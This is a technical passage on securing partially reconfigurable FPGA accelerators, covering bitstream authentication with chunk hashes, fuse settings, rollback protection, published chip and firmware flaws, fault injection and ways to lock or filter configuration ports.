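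AMD's *Software* (2025) describes a solution for the Zynq UltraScale+ that needs only a small amount of internal memory. The boot loader divides the bitstream into blocks of 8 MB and works through each one in chunks of 56 KB:

1. It copies a chunk into internal memory, calculates its hash and adds the hash to a list, which is also in internal memory. It repeats this for the whole block.
2. It checks the signature.
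3. It fetches the first chunk again, hashes it and compares the result with the list.
4. If the hashes match, it sends this internal copy to the configuration port, through the decryption circuit if necessary. It then does the same for each remaining chunk.

If an attacker changes the file before the first reading, the signature check fails. If they change it between the two readings, the affected chunk no longer matches its hash. Changing a chunk after the second reading has no effect, because the boot loader sends the copy already stored inside the chip. This works only if the signature check uses the data from the first reading. If the boot loader fetched the block again for that check, an attacker could supply the genuine version for that check only.

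The internal memory needed is easy to calculate. A block of 8 MB is 8,192 KB, and

8,192 / 56 ≈ 146.3,

so there are 147 chunks, the last of them only 16 KB. Each SHA-3 hash has 384 bits, or 48 bytes, so the list takes

147 × 48 = 7,056 bytes ≈ 6.9 KB.

Together with the 56 KB buffer, this comes to 62.9 KB, which rounds to the 63 KB of internal memory that Xilinx specifies for authenticating bitstreams loaded from Linux.

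AMD chose 56 KB for performance, and other chunk sizes would work. With chunks of *c* bytes, the buffer and the list take about

*c* + 48 × 8,388,608 / *c*

bytes. This is smallest when *c* is about 20 KB, which would reduce the total to about 39 KB. There would then be nearly three times as many chunks to handle.

A 3.86 MB module has 68 chunks, and its list would take only about 3.3 KB. The main drawback is that the firmware has to read and hash the whole module twice, which makes a swap slower.

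A mismatch can also occur after the boot loader has sent some chunks to the FPGA. AMD's boot loader then resets all the FPGA's logic and stops. That is reasonable at start-up, but during a module swap it would also stop the static region and every other module. A less disruptive response would be to keep the affected region isolated and load a known good module. Until that module loads, the region would contain parts of two different modules, although the chunks already written would all be genuine.

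Xilinx's firmware can also check the signature directly in external memory, without using the internal buffer. This is safe only if nobody untrusted can write to that memory between the check and the load. The check would catch a module that someone had altered on a memory card, but would not reliably catch one that an attacker with root access changed just after the check. Xilinx recommends using internal memory, but before the 2019.1 release, the default internal buffer overwrote memory that the boot loader used, which could prevent a warm restart.

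### Who decides that a signature is required?

On the Zynq UltraScale+, the Linux program that requests a load also specifies the bitstream's type. A program with root access could therefore label a malicious module as an ordinary unsigned file. If the firmware always accepted that label, signatures would protect the board only against attackers who did not control Linux.

The firmware appears to have its own rule, based on the device's fuses. AMD's *XilFPGA BSP Configuration Settings* (2022) lists an option to skip the fuse checks before configuring the FPGA, but it is off by default, so standard firmware checks them. AMD does not name the fuses in its description, but they probably include the ones that make encryption and RSA signatures compulsory.

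The boot loader follows similar rules. Xilinx's *Zynq UltraScale+ FSBL* explains that the boot loader by default requires encryption for everything it loads once the owner has set the encryption fuse. AMD's *Boot Time Security* (2025) describes an option, off by default, to load signed files as if they were unsigned. It applies only if the RSA fuse is unset and the boot file is not itself set to require authentication.

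A board with standard firmware and the RSA fuse set probably refuses unsigned modules, regardless of what is declared in Linux. If the fuse is not set, the board accepts them, even if its developers sign all their own modules. An owner can test this by trying to load a harmless unsigned module on a board with the final fuse settings.

Whoever builds the firmware can weaken the rule. Xilinx's change log for version 6.2 of the loading library lists the new option to skip the fuse checks and a way to leave secure loading out of the PMU firmware. An attacker could not easily install a weaker version on a board with the RSA fuse set, because the boot loader would check the firmware's signature. But a company could sign and ship such a version by mistake.

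Requiring encryption instead of a signature may not help. Linux can supply a key along with an encrypted bitstream, and Xilinx does not restrict such keys the way it restricts the key stored in the chip. An attacker with root access could encrypt a malicious module with a new key and supply both. The authentication tag would be correct, but it would show only that the file matched the attacker's key.

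The key stored in the chip is better protected. The firmware uses it for a bitstream only if the bitstream is also signed or the developers built the firmware for a trusted environment. The chip also blocks this key after start-up if the first boot loader was not encrypted, according to AMD's manual, which Fiergolski and Suvorov quote in *fpga*, a proposed change to the U-Boot boot loader.

On Versal chips, the image itself indicates whether it is signed, so the caller does not have to label it. Linux uses the same procedure to load signed and unsigned images, according to Xilinx's *Solution Versal PL Programming*. An attacker can no longer mislabel a file, but the driver still accepts unsigned images. The firmware has to reject them, and whether it does again depends on the owner's settings. This matters even more with an optional Versal feature that starts Linux before configuring any of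 the FPGA's logic (AMD's *Segmented Configuration* (2026)), because Linux may then supply the static region as well as the modules.

Altera's rule for the Agilex 7 is the clearest. Once the owner has programmed a root key, the chip rejects unsigned bitstreams and those signed with a different key. Altera's tutorial uses a temporary root key that is lost at power-off, while a product would have the key's hash in its fuses. The tutorial demonstrates the rule with full bitstreams, but the rule should also cover partial ones because the Secure Device Manager handles all configuration on the chip.

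### Building a check into the static region

If the chip offers no suitable check, designers can build one in the static region. This circuit can authenticate and decrypt each partial bitstream by any method they choose, then pass the unencrypted frames to the ICAP. This is a legitimate use of the rule that allows unencrypted files through the ICAP.

AMD supplies a configuration controller for the static region, but designers may have to add their own checks. AMD's *Dynamic Function eXchange Controller IP* (2025) warns that the controller does not account for designs in which one reconfigurable region contains others, so these designs need extra circuitry to block incompatible modules. A signature check could go in the same place, between the stored file and the ICAP.

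The change-after-check problem applies here too, since most modules are too big to hold inside the static region. One solution puts a signed list of chunk hashes at the start of the file. The circuit checks the list's signature, keeps the list in internal memory and then checks each chunk against its hash as it arrives. Unlike the boot loader's method, this reads the module only once.

An accelerator with a fixed set of modules could be simpler still, because its designers could build the lists of hashes into the static region. The accelerator would then not have to check any signatures during swaps. Chen and colleagues' vehicle detector has four modules, each with a 4 MB file. With 56 KB chunks and 48-byte hashes, the lists for all four would take less than 15 KB. This would be a practical version of the list of approved files that Johnson and colleagues suggested. Adding a fifth module,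 however, would require a new static design or a secure way to update the lists.

A circuit that checks tags needs a secret key. If the key is part of the static design, the owner has to encrypt the full bitstream so that nobody can read the key from the flash chip. A circuit that checks signatures needs only a public key, and hash lists need no key. But an attacker who can replace the full bitstream could change the public key or the lists, or remove the check. The chip therefore has to authenticate its first full bitstream, which Virtex and Kintex chips can do.

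Cryptography can take much longer than the swap. *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for clouds that use FPGAs from several manufacturers. The supplier of a module encrypts its key once for a group of FPGAs, and each approved FPGA can recover the key separately. The cloud operator passes on the messages but never receives the keys. An FPGA accepts a module only after checking the supplier's authorisation and the file's integrity, and the check is tied to that device.

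In Debnath and colleagues' test, the complete decryption process took 191 ms in software on the Arm processor of a ZC702, a board with an older Zynq chip. That is about 19 times as long as one of Chen and colleagues' 10 ms swaps. That delay would be acceptable when a customer first installs a module, but not for an accelerator that changes modules several times per image. Such a system could do the slow check once, save the chunk hashes inside the chip and check later swaps using only the hashes. The test does not show how fast a dedicated circuit in the static region would be.

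A check in the static region also covers only the files that pass through it. If the JTAG port is still open, someone with a debug cable could send a partial bitstream straight to it and overwrite the checking circuit.

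## How can authentication fail to keep a malicious module out?

A chip can check every signature and still load a harmful module, in several ways that a longer key would not prevent. The owner may have signed a module that already contained a trojan, or an attacker may reload a genuine module that the owner has since replaced. The check may have a flaw, and electrical interference can corrupt a module after it has passed.

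### A valid signature on a bad module

A signature covers whatever file the signing computer receives. An attacker who controls that computer, or the one that builds the module, can get a trojan signed without breaking any cryptography. If the company signs through an online service, a stolen account may be enough, even though the private key never leaves the service. Revoking the key afterwards blocks the trojan, but also every good module signed with it.

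Attackers can exploit flaws in the design software. AMD (2026) reported one in the Windows version of Vivado, the program that produces bitstreams for its chips. Someone with an ordinary account on the computer could use it to gain higher privileges and possibly run their own code. AMD fixed this flaw in version 2025.2 but will not fix a similar one in Vivado's documentation viewer because it is retiring that tool. AMD's August 2026 bulletin, *Vitis™ Vulnerabilities*, lists four more similar flaws in another of its development tools.

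An attacker needs access to the build computer to exploit any of these flaws, and AMD does not report that anyone has used them to alter a bitstream. They matter most on a shared build server, where one user could change what everyone else builds.

The August bulletin also covers a flaw in a library for elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker with local access can learn information about the private key from the library's running time. The library uses a curve best known from Bitcoin, so the flaw probably affects few bitstream keys. A company that signed modules with this library would have to replace the key as well as the software.

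Reproducible builds protect against a compromised build computer. If the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same file, a company can build each module on two separately managed computers and sign it only if the hashes match. The comparison has to ignore the build date, which bitstream files can contain. An attacker would then have to compromise both computers in the same way.

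Matching files do not show that the source code or the tools are clean. Ahmed and colleagues' FINN-Tro, for example, is hidden in FINN, the framework that generates the accelerator. Two computers with the same altered copy of FINN would produce identical files, each containing the trojan.

Requiring several people to approve each module protects against a stolen account or a dishonest employee. The Zynq UltraScale+ checks only one signature on the bitstream, so the company has to enforce this rule before signing. The company can also split the private key into shares. In a two-of-three scheme, any two holders can sign together, so a thief with one share can't sign, and the company still can if it loses one. The shares produce an ordinary signature, so the chip needs no changes. But both signers will still approve the trojan if they rely on a file from the same compromised computer.

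A trojan already in the source code will pass all these checks unless a reviewer recognises it. Review is hardest for circuits from outside suppliers, who may not provide readable source code. When they don't, the company can only examine the finished circuit, using the scanning tools discussed later.

A chip can also come to trust the wrong signer. AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* warns owners who do not use signatures that an attacker could program their own key into the unused key fuses. The attacker could then run their own code on the device or lock the owner out, perhaps for a ransom. Nobody can reset the fuses, so the owner could not erase the attacker's key. Owners therefore need to prevent unauthorised programming of the fuses even on products that never check a signature.

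### A genuine module in the wrong place or at the wrong time

A signature does not normally expire. Suppose a company discovers that version 1 of a module can read other users' data, and replaces it with version 2. An attacker who has kept version 1 can put it back, and the chip will accept it because its signature is still valid. This rollback attack requires no key, only the old file and a way to get it loaded. The old file is often easy to find, for example in an earlier software update.

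The usual remedy is a version counter. Each module has a version number *v*, which the signature covers, and the device stores the lowest version it will accept, *v*_min. It loads a module only if

*v* ≥ *v*_min.

After an important update, the device raises *v*_min, the lowest module version it accepts. An attacker cannot change a module's version number, *v*, without invalidating its signature, but the device must also prevent the attacker from lowering *v*_min. If the device kept *v*_min in an ordinary Linux file, an attacker with root access could restore an old copy of that file together with the old module.

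Fuses are a safer place to store the minimum version number the device will accept, but they run out. If each increase uses one fuse, 32 fuses are enough for eight years of quarterly updates. A company can make them last longer by raising the minimum only when an update fixes a security flaw.

Revoking a signing key also blocks old modules, though less precisely. On the Zynq UltraScale+, a company could sign each generation of modules with a new secondary key and revoke the previous one. It would have to re-sign every module, even the unchanged ones, and deliver them all before the revocation took effect.

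If each module in an accelerator has its own version counter, the system might combine an old prefill module with a new decoding module, even if nobody has tested that pair. One solution is a signed list with a single version number and the hashes of all current modules. The controller accepts only modules on the newest list, so the whole set changes together.

A module can also be current but built for another design. If a company uses one signing key for two products, a module built for the first will pass the signature check on the second. As described earlier, AMD's hardware does not detect this mismatch.

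The revision number that AMD's software can store in a bitstream can reveal a module from another design but not an older module from the same design, because AMD tells developers to use the same number for all of a design's files. The separate identifier in front of the file can distinguish modules from the same design, but the signature has to cover it, or an attacker could put the expected identifier on a different module.

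The signed information should therefore include the product, the static region's revision, and the module's intended region, function, and version. The function matters because genuine modules can be swapped. If someone swapped the names of PD-Swap's two attention modules on a board that checked only signatures, both would pass, and the system would load the decoding module for prefill. Inference would probably fail, although neither module contained a trojan.

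The firmware that checks modules needs the same protection against rollback. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall an old signed version and bring back a flaw that the manufacturer has fixed.

### Flaws in the chip

Some flaws are in the chip's permanent circuits, which no update can change. The best known is Starbleed, which lets an attacker who can reach a configuration port read an encrypted bitstream and load an altered one. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) described it as a full break of the bitstream encryption on Xilinx's 7 series. It also affects the older Virtex-6, with some limits. CASA, the researchers' institute in Bochum, noted that the alteration could be a hardware trojan and that only replacing the chip removes the flaw.

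The researchers reported their findings to Xilinx in September 2019 and published them the following April. They disagreed with the company about how close an attacker has to be to the chip. The Hacker News (2020) quoted them as saying that the attack needs no sophisticated tools and could work remotely on some systems. Xilinx replied that the attack was about as complex as known attacks that measure a chip's power consumption, and so did not make the chips less secure. A company spokesperson told All About Circuits, an electronics news site, that the only proven method required close physical access.

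Xilinx's point is strong if the configuration port leads only to a connector inside a locked case. But some boards have a processor connected to the port, and an attacker who takes over its software would not need to be near the chip.

Starbleed makes little difference to an attacker who can already send files to the ICAP, because that port accepts unencrypted partial bitstreams. It matters mainly for the full bitstream, because an attacker could replace the whole static region and leave out any module check the designers built into it.

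Xilinx improved the protection in the UltraScale generations, but it still depends on the owner's settings, according to *JustSTART* and an earlier paper from the same line of research, *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022). To be safe from both Starbleed and the newer attack, the owner has to use the fuses to require encryption and RSA signatures.

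The newer attack, also called JustSTART, lets an UltraScale or UltraScale+ FPGA start a design whose RSA signature is invalid. The attacker must be able to replace the stored bitstream or reach a configuration port. The attack works even if a fuse has been set to make RSA signatures compulsory, but setting the fuse that makes encryption compulsory prevents it.

The researchers found the flaw by sending automatically varied bitstreams to a development board that required RSA signatures. In one experiment, they tried 32,768 files in 17 hours. None had a valid signature, but two started without an error. The researchers also tried to extend the attack to break the encryption, but failed. They did not test Zynq chips, which rely on processors for configuration and would need a different method.

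MITRE's *CVE-2023-20570* (2024), the public record of the flaw, lists all versions of the Alveo cards based on these chips as affected. AMD published its advisory in February 2024. Because the flaw is in the hardware, AMD recommends requiring encryption. If the owner does not need to keep the design secret, the encryption key needs no special protection. RSA signatures must then stay compulsory, because without them anyone who knew the key could encrypt a file that the chip would accept.

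JustSTART concerns the full bitstream, but it also weakens protection against malicious modules. When these chips use RSA, they accept partial bitstreams only through the ICAP, without encryption or authentication. Any check on the modules must therefore be in the static region, which JustSTART lets an attacker replace.

Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) investigated in *Patching FPGAs* what an attacker can do once the protection has failed. They added circuits to OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, running on a 7 series chip. These circuits could leak an encryption key and replace instructions in a running program. The researchers did not have to work out the whole design from its bitstream, but they had its source code, which made the right signals easier to find than in a closed product. They advise using an FPGA as a root of trust only when attackers cannot alter its bitstream.

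AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) reports that a researcher with specialised laboratory equipment could read partial bitstreams as they passed through the ICAP of a 7 series chip. This breaks the secrecy of modules that are decrypted in the static region, but it does not help an attacker pass a signature check there, because the public key used for the check is not secret.

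### Flaws in the firmware

Firmware flaws are easier to repair, provided the board's owner installs the update. AMD's *Design Advisory for Zynq-7000* (2022) describes a physical attack that might bypass the boot loader's authentication and load a malicious image. Because the boot loader is software, a corrected version can remove the flaw.

Three bulletins since 2025 concern the firmware that handles modules on newer chips. One of them, AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware*, covers CVE-2025-0038. Besides loading modules, the PMU firmware performs cryptographic operations, readback, and fuse access for other processors on the chip. A request includes a memory address, but the firmware did not check whether the requesting processor was allowed to use that address. A processor could therefore access protected memory through the firmware.

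AMD rated this flaw as medium severity and added a check in version 2025.2. Developers have to switch the check on and specify which memory each processor may use. On older versions, AMD recommends disabling the affected services if the chip runs untrusted software. In versions 2018.3 and 2019.1, one setting controls both readback and module loading. An accelerator that swaps modules could no longer do so if its developers followed this advice, so they would have to update. AMD also recommends turning on the chip's hardware memory protection, which is off by default.

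AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* (2025) describes a related high-severity flaw that also affects the Kria boards. Arm Trusted Firmware, which forwards Linux's requests to load modules, ignored whether a request came from secure software, so untrusted software could potentially reach secure memory and cryptographic operations, or switch parts of the chip on and off. AMD fixed this in version 2025.2 as well.

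Versal chips had the same kind of missing memory check as the PMU firmware, according to AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* (2025). AMD found this flaw itself and released a patch in February 2026, nearly nine months after the first bulletin. The patch also covers the Alveo V70 and V80 cards.

None of the three bulletins reports that an attacker could load an unsigned module. But a signature check depends on memory that untrusted software cannot change. On the Zynq UltraScale+, this memory holds the list of chunk hashes. It is unclear whether an attacker could use any of these flaws to change that list, so it would be unwise to rely on the check until the board has been updated.

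In November 2025, AMD disclosed five flaws in the drivers for Alveo cards, including one that could give a local user control of the operating system's kernel. If the management driver runs on the same system, the attacker could then turn off its signature check. A customer in a virtual machine would gain control only of that virtual machine. Version 2025.1 of the drivers fixed all five flaws.

### Damage after the check

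A module can also change after it passes the check. An attacker might alter the copy in memory, which the chunk hashes described earlier prevent, or interfere electrically while the module loads. Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (*Hacking the Fabric*, 2024) tested electrical interference on a PYNQ-Z1. They divided the FPGA among several simulated users, one of whom ran a circuit that wasted power. Switching on that circuit disturbed the shared power supply while a configuration controller was loading another user's module.

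The first test used three small modules that made the board's lights blink. With the usual CRC error check on, the controller detected damage in one module and refused to load it. The controller would not load any module until it had stored all three correctly, so the attacker denied service to every user.

With the check off, all three modules loaded. In 200 attempts, two of them worked normally every time, while the third made the lights blink irregularly.

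The next test used a multiply-accumulate module, which multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results to a running total. Neural networks do this constantly. Chaudhuri and colleagues measured the error as

*e* = |correct total − actual total| / correct total.

The inputs were random numbers from 1 to 10, with an average of 5.5. After 1,000 pairs, the total should therefore be about

1,000 × 5.5 × 5.5 = 30,250.

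The damaged module gave 7,673, about a quarter of the expected total, which agrees with the reported error of 0.74, or 74%. Across all the reported results, the totals differed from the correct values by 66 to 89%. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not report testing this module with the error check on, but the check would probably have stopped it from loading, as it did with the damaged lights module.

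This damage is random, unlike a trojan's. The attacker chooses when to interfere but not which bits change, so they could not use this method to make a network misread one particular road sign. Errors this large would probably ruin most of a network's answers, and even a short accuracy test would reveal them. The experiment did not include a complete neural network.

The interference needs to last only milliseconds, so a slow voltage sensor could miss it. The damage remains until the system reloads the region, and by then the attacker's circuit may have been inactive for hours.

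The simplest defence is to leave the CRC error check on, since it is well suited to detecting random damage like this. Chaudhuri and colleagues used unencrypted files and note that encrypted ones lack this check. For encrypted files, an authentication tag should detect the damage if the chip checks the final copy before using it, but the experiment did not test this.

Detecting the damage does not prevent the denial of service. A better controller would reject only the damaged module and retry the load. It could also pause untrusted modules in other regions during each load. Each pause would last 10 ms if swaps took as long as they do in Chen and colleagues' vehicle detector.

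### Which failure requires the least access?

The table ranks the four failures from the least access to the most.

| Failure | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Old or mismatched module | A genuine signed file, and permission to request a load or replace a stored file | The old module's flaws, or a malfunction |
| Damage during loading | A circuit already running on the same FPGA while another module loads | Random errors or denial of service |
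| Flaw in the check | Usually a configuration port, the stored bitstream, or software running on one of the chip's processors | Often a circuit of the attacker's choice, but this depends on the flaw |
| Valid signature on a bad module | Control of the source code, the build computer or the signing process | A trojan on every device that accepts the signature |

The ranking of these attacks by the access they require can vary between systems. On an FPGA shared by several users, any user might be able to run a circuit that disturbs the others, but only the operator can choose which stored files to load. Causing damage during loading would then require the least access. Getting a malicious module signed usually requires the most access, but the attacker never has to touch the victim's board.

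## Does locking the configuration ports close the route?

Locking the configuration ports cannot keep every malicious module out of an accelerator that swaps modules, because the accelerator needs at least one working port to load the genuine ones. Locks can reduce the number of open ports, ideally to a single port protected by a check that the designers control. An accelerator that never swaps modules can lock every port once its full bitstream has loaded.

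An attacker who can replace the stored full bitstream could still supply a design that leaves the ports open the next time the chip starts. Most port locks therefore depend on the chip authenticating the first bitstream it loads.

### Closing the external ports

JTAG is the most obvious port to close on a finished product, since anyone with a debug cable can use it. AMD's *JTAG Port Disable (Passive)* (2025) describes two ways to do this on UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips. One is an option in the full bitstream that closes the port after that bitstream has loaded. An attacker could change the option in the stored file, but a chip that authenticates the file would then fail to start.

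The owner can also program a fuse that permanently disconnects the port's external pins. AMD expects owners to do this near the end of production, because factories use JTAG to test finished boards. AMD's *Disabling the JTAG Interface* (2025) documents the same fuse and notes that the 7 series needs a different procedure.

These chips also have an internal JTAG port, which a circuit on the FPGA can drive. The bitstream option closes both the internal and external ports, but only while the design is loaded. The fuse closes the external pins at all times but redirects the connection to the FPGA's own logic, so AMD considers it effective only if the chip also requires authentication, or if JTAG needs to be closed only while the owner's design is running. Using the option and the fuse together gives better protection than using either alone.

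AMD's table of bitstream settings describes the option more narrowly, as cutting JTAG's communication with one internal block, and the option is off by default. An owner should therefore connect a debug cable to a finished board and check that the port no longer responds.

On the Zynq UltraScale+, software can reopen JTAG after a secure start. Xilinx's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC JTAG Enable in U-Boot* shows how to add this ability to a boot loader, and its demonstration includes no access control. Software cannot reopen JTAG if the owner has programmed the fuse that disables it. Otherwise, the lock's security depends on the software that controls it.

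A permanent lock makes repairs harder because the owner's engineers lose the port too. On Versal chips, the JTAG fuse limits them to reading the chip's identification code, according to AMD's *TAP Controller Instruction Availability* (2026). AMD's *Authenticated JTAG* (2026) describes an alternative in which the port stays mostly closed until it receives a message with a valid signature. If the signature is bad, the chip can log the message or shut itself down. Efinix's *Securing Bitstreams* describes another compromise, a fuse that blocks only the JTAG instructions for programming fuses. This would prevent someone from installing their own key but leave the other JTAG functions available.

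SelectMAP usually needs no separate lock. Its pins double as ordinary inputs and outputs, and by default AMD's software gives them to the design after start-up. Albartus and colleagues point out that the ICAP stops working if the designer keeps SelectMAP running. SelectMAP is therefore already off in any accelerator that swaps parts of its design through the ICAP.

### Closing the internal ports

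A circuit can use the ICAP only if the design includes it, so a designer can close this port by leaving it out. This protects an accelerator only if the remaining ports are closed or checked, because someone with access to another port could load a circuit that contains an ICAP, as Klix and colleagues did through Amazon's shell.

On Zynq chips, a software setting determines whether the processor port or the ICAP can reach configuration memory. After start-up, the ICAP is inaccessible until software enables it. An example design that Xilinx published in 2021 has an ICAP in its static region, but a program on the Arm cores loads the modules through the processor port.

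This setting prevents a circuit from using the ICAP without help from software. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls that software, because they could switch to the ICAP or use the processor port. A lock works better in the firmware that operates the processor port. This firmware can leave out the loading service if the board never swaps circuits, or reserve it for one trusted component if the board does. *TPM2.0-Supported Runtime Customizable TEE on FPGA-SoC with User-Controllable vTPM* uses the second approach to keep ordinary Linux away from the port.

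### What do AMD's readback security levels block?

AMD's design software has another setting, readback security, which is off by default. Level 1 disables readback, the reading of configuration memory from a working FPGA. Level 2 also restricts writing to that memory, but AMD's documents are inconsistent about how much.

Albartus and colleagues found a user guide that says Level 2 disables readback and reconfiguration, with no exceptions. An application note from the same company says that Level 2 prevents partial reconfiguration over external ports, which leaves the ICAP open. A designer who read only the user guide could wrongly conclude that nobody could change the circuits once Level 2 was set.

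AMD's November 2023 rules for partial reconfiguration support the narrower reading. At Level 2, they forbid reconfiguration through external ports but not through the ICAP. AMD trusts the ICAP because only the chip's user can put one into a design. This assumption is fair when one company writes the whole design, but much weaker when the design contains circuits from outside suppliers or when the user is a cloud customer.

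Albartus and colleagues demonstrated this on a design with an encrypted bitstream. Encryption prevented readback through the external ports, but the ICAP still returned the design's frames unencrypted, because the chip decrypts the bitstream as it loads it into configuration memory. A malicious core with access to the ICAP could therefore copy a design that its owner believed was secret.

The levels are also what AMD calls a "soft" control. They depend on a bit in the bitstream. AMD warns in another application note that an attacker can easily defeat the readback lock on a chip that does not use encryption or authentication. Klix and colleagues add that someone who controls an ICAP can change some security settings while the chip is running.

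| Lock | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| JTAG option in the bitstream | External and internal JTAG while the design is loaded | JTAG before the design loads, and the other ports |
| JTAG fuse | The external JTAG pins, permanently | Internal JTAG and the other ports |
| Readback security, Level 2 | Partial reconfiguration through external ports | The ICAP |
| Design without an ICAP | The ICAP, unless someone loads a circuit that adds one | External ports and, on Zynq chips, the processor port |
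| Port setting on Zynq chips | The port that software has not selected | The selected port |

The exception at Level 2 is useful for an accelerator that swaps modules through the ICAP. The accelerator's designers can authenticate the full bitstream, select Level 2 and send every module through a checking circuit in the static region. An attacker with a debug cable could then no longer bypass that circuit by sending a partial bitstream to JTAG. The accelerator's security would depend on the checking circuit and on who else can reach the ICAP.

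### One open port can lead to others

Klix and colleagues ran a design with an ICAP on Amazon's machines, then used that one port to add the internal JTAG port, which Amazon's server would have rejected.

The chip's fuses are accessible only through JTAG, so the new port let the researchers read every fuse register except the one that holds the encryption key. They also obtained each chip's serial number, which Amazon hides from its customers. They programmed fuses only on their own hardware, but Amazon confirmed that it knew of nothing that would have prevented them from programming fuses in the cloud.

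AMD found another route while investigating the report by Klix and colleagues. An attacker with access to the ICAP could also reach the flash memory that stores the board's start-up file, then erase or replace that file. The researchers did not test this, but AMD confirmed it and listed 19 affected devices. By replacing the file, the attacker could make a trojan survive power-off, unless the chip authenticates the file at the next start.

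An owner can limit this damage by programming the security fuses before anyone else does, including those that forbid further changes. Klix and colleagues consider this highly effective against permanent harm. But the owner can then no longer change the keys or settings either, and a mistake could ruin the chip. The FPGAs in Amazon's older F1 servers retail for about $40,000 each, so an operator would want to be sure of the settings before programming the fuses.

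### A firewall in front of the ICAP

Some designs need the ICAP, so Albartus and colleagues propose putting a firewall in front of it. The firewall is a circuit in the shell or static region, and only it connects directly to the port. Users send the firewall a request for each frame instead of a complete bitstream. The request specifies whether to read or write, the frame's address and, for a write, the new contents.

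The firewall ignores the request if the address is outside the range that belongs to that user. Otherwise, it carries out the request by writing its own commands for the ICAP, so users cannot send the port any other command.

Restricting each tenant or core to the configuration frames in its assigned region would have stopped the experiment in which one simulated tenant read another's AES key, because the key was in frames outside the attacker's region. A third-party core that manages module swaps could still replace modules in its own region, but it could not access the circuit elsewhere on the chip that fetches a network's weights.

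The firewall does not examine what the frames do. A module that contains a trojan and stays inside its own region would pass, as would a circuit designed to waste power. Albartus and colleagues considered adding a scanner for malicious circuits but expect it would need more computing power than the chip has available.

An address filter has another gap on AMD's chips, where some of the static region's wires may run through a reconfigurable region. The module's owner is allowed to write the frames that configure those wires, so a malicious module could cut or redirect one without using a forbidden address. Designers who rely on such a filter would need to keep static wires out of the reconfigurable region or check the settings within each frame.

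The firewall also makes swaps slower, because AMD's bitstreams normally use a compressed format that writes frames faster than one request at a time. Albartus and colleagues do not measure the delay, but it is possible to estimate. An UltraScale+ frame has 93 words of 32 bits, or 372 bytes, so the 3.86 MB module from the earlier examples has about 10,400 frames. If the port accepts one word per clock cycle and the firewall adds *k* cycles to each frame, the load takes

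*t* = 10,400 × (93 + *k*) / *f*.

At 200 MHz with no extra cycles, this takes about 4.8 ms. Ten extra cycles per frame would raise it to about 5.4 ms, and 93 would double it to 9.7 ms. Losing compression would add further delay. A language-model accelerator that swaps once per request could probably tolerate the delay, but a camera system that loads several modules per image might not.

Klix and colleagues recommend a firewall only for unusual cases, because they expect it to be expensive to develop and because a bug in it could expose the port it is meant to protect. For a cloud operator, they prefer to ban the ICAP from customers' designs, which takes only a simple check at upload. The ban also excludes legitimate uses, such as an AMD circuit that repairs configuration bits flipped by radiation.

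A company that runs only its own accelerator has an easier task. Its configuration controller can be the only circuit connected to the ICAP, so the controller could check the addresses in each file instead of forwarding the file unread.

### Checking the region before the file reaches the chip

Altera's region validation does a similar job earlier, when the FPGA's owner generates the partial bitstream, and adds no time to a swap. It is finer-grained than a filter on whole frames because Intel's software limits each module to its own configuration bits.

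If the owner signs each module only after this validation, the chip can refuse any file that has not been through both steps. Intel says that on Stratix 10 chips, a signed partial bitstream must also match the static region already on the chip. According to Intel's May 2025 guide, neither validation nor signatures work in designs that allow later updates to part of the static region.

AMD sells a circuit called the Security Monitor that can watch partial reconfiguration. AMD's *Physical Security* says it also monitors the JTAG port and can erase a stored encryption key when it detects tampering. Albartus and colleagues could not establish exactly how the monitor works, because most of the information seems to require a non-disclosure agreement. Public documents don't show whether it would stop a module that writes outside its region, so an accelerator's owner would have to ask AMD before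 relying on it.

### Keeping the port in the operator's shell

Cloud operators keep a configuration port open for their own use, as on Xilinx's Alveo cards, where the operator's host controls the ICAP. This arrangement fails if customers can get a port of their own. Klix and colleagues got one and used it to load a ring oscillator, a continuously switching loop of logic that Amazon's server forbids. The oscillator was harmless and used only 15 lookup tables, but it ran on Amazon's machines without passing the server's checks.

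The same loop can serve as a clock. Amazon's shell can stop a customer's clock if the design draws too much power, but a design that generates its own clock can keep running. Amazon later banned the ICAP in customers' designs, which removed this way around the shell.

The customer has no comparable protection against the operator. Albartus and colleagues note that a malicious operator could use the shell's ICAP to read or change a customer's circuits. Keeping the port in the shell therefore suits a company that trusts its cloud provider and mainly fears other customers, but a company without that trust would need evidence from the chip itself.

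### Could a fixed accelerator do the same work?

Many accelerators can run a different network without changing their circuits. AMD's DPU and Brainwave, which Microsoft used to run networks in its data centres, are processors built from the FPGA's logic, and they change networks by loading new weights and instructions. The owner can therefore close the configuration ports after start-up. If the owner leaves them open, a fixed accelerator is no safer than one that swaps circuits, because the chip will accept a partial bitstream whether or not the designers planned for one.

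The loss of efficiency depends on how much the networks differ. In results from 2018, Microsoft's engineers ran several recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) on a Brainwave processor with a peak speed of 48 trillion operations per second. The largest network used about 75% of that capacity, and the smallest used less than 1%. The processor's arithmetic units suited large matrices, so small ones left most of them idle. One small network wasted hardware in this way but still finished in under half a millisecond.

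DPUConfig gives a rough idea of how much energy efficiency a fixed DPU would lose. Under heavy memory load, always using the fastest DPU configuration gave only 35% of the best possible efficiency, but an owner who chose a good compromise configuration would probably lose less. A fixed DPU would also avoid the delay of reconfiguring the hardware, though not the longer delay of loading new instructions.

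For language models, the PD-Swap results allow a more direct comparison. At their best reported speeds, the swapping accelerator takes about 36 ms per token and the static one 40 ms. The swap adds a visible delay of about 14 ms, so the swapping design catches up after

14 / (40 − 36) = 3.5,

or about four tokens. With 2,048 tokens of text, the static design takes about twice as long per token. A user who asks short questions would hardly notice the difference, but someone who works with long documents would.

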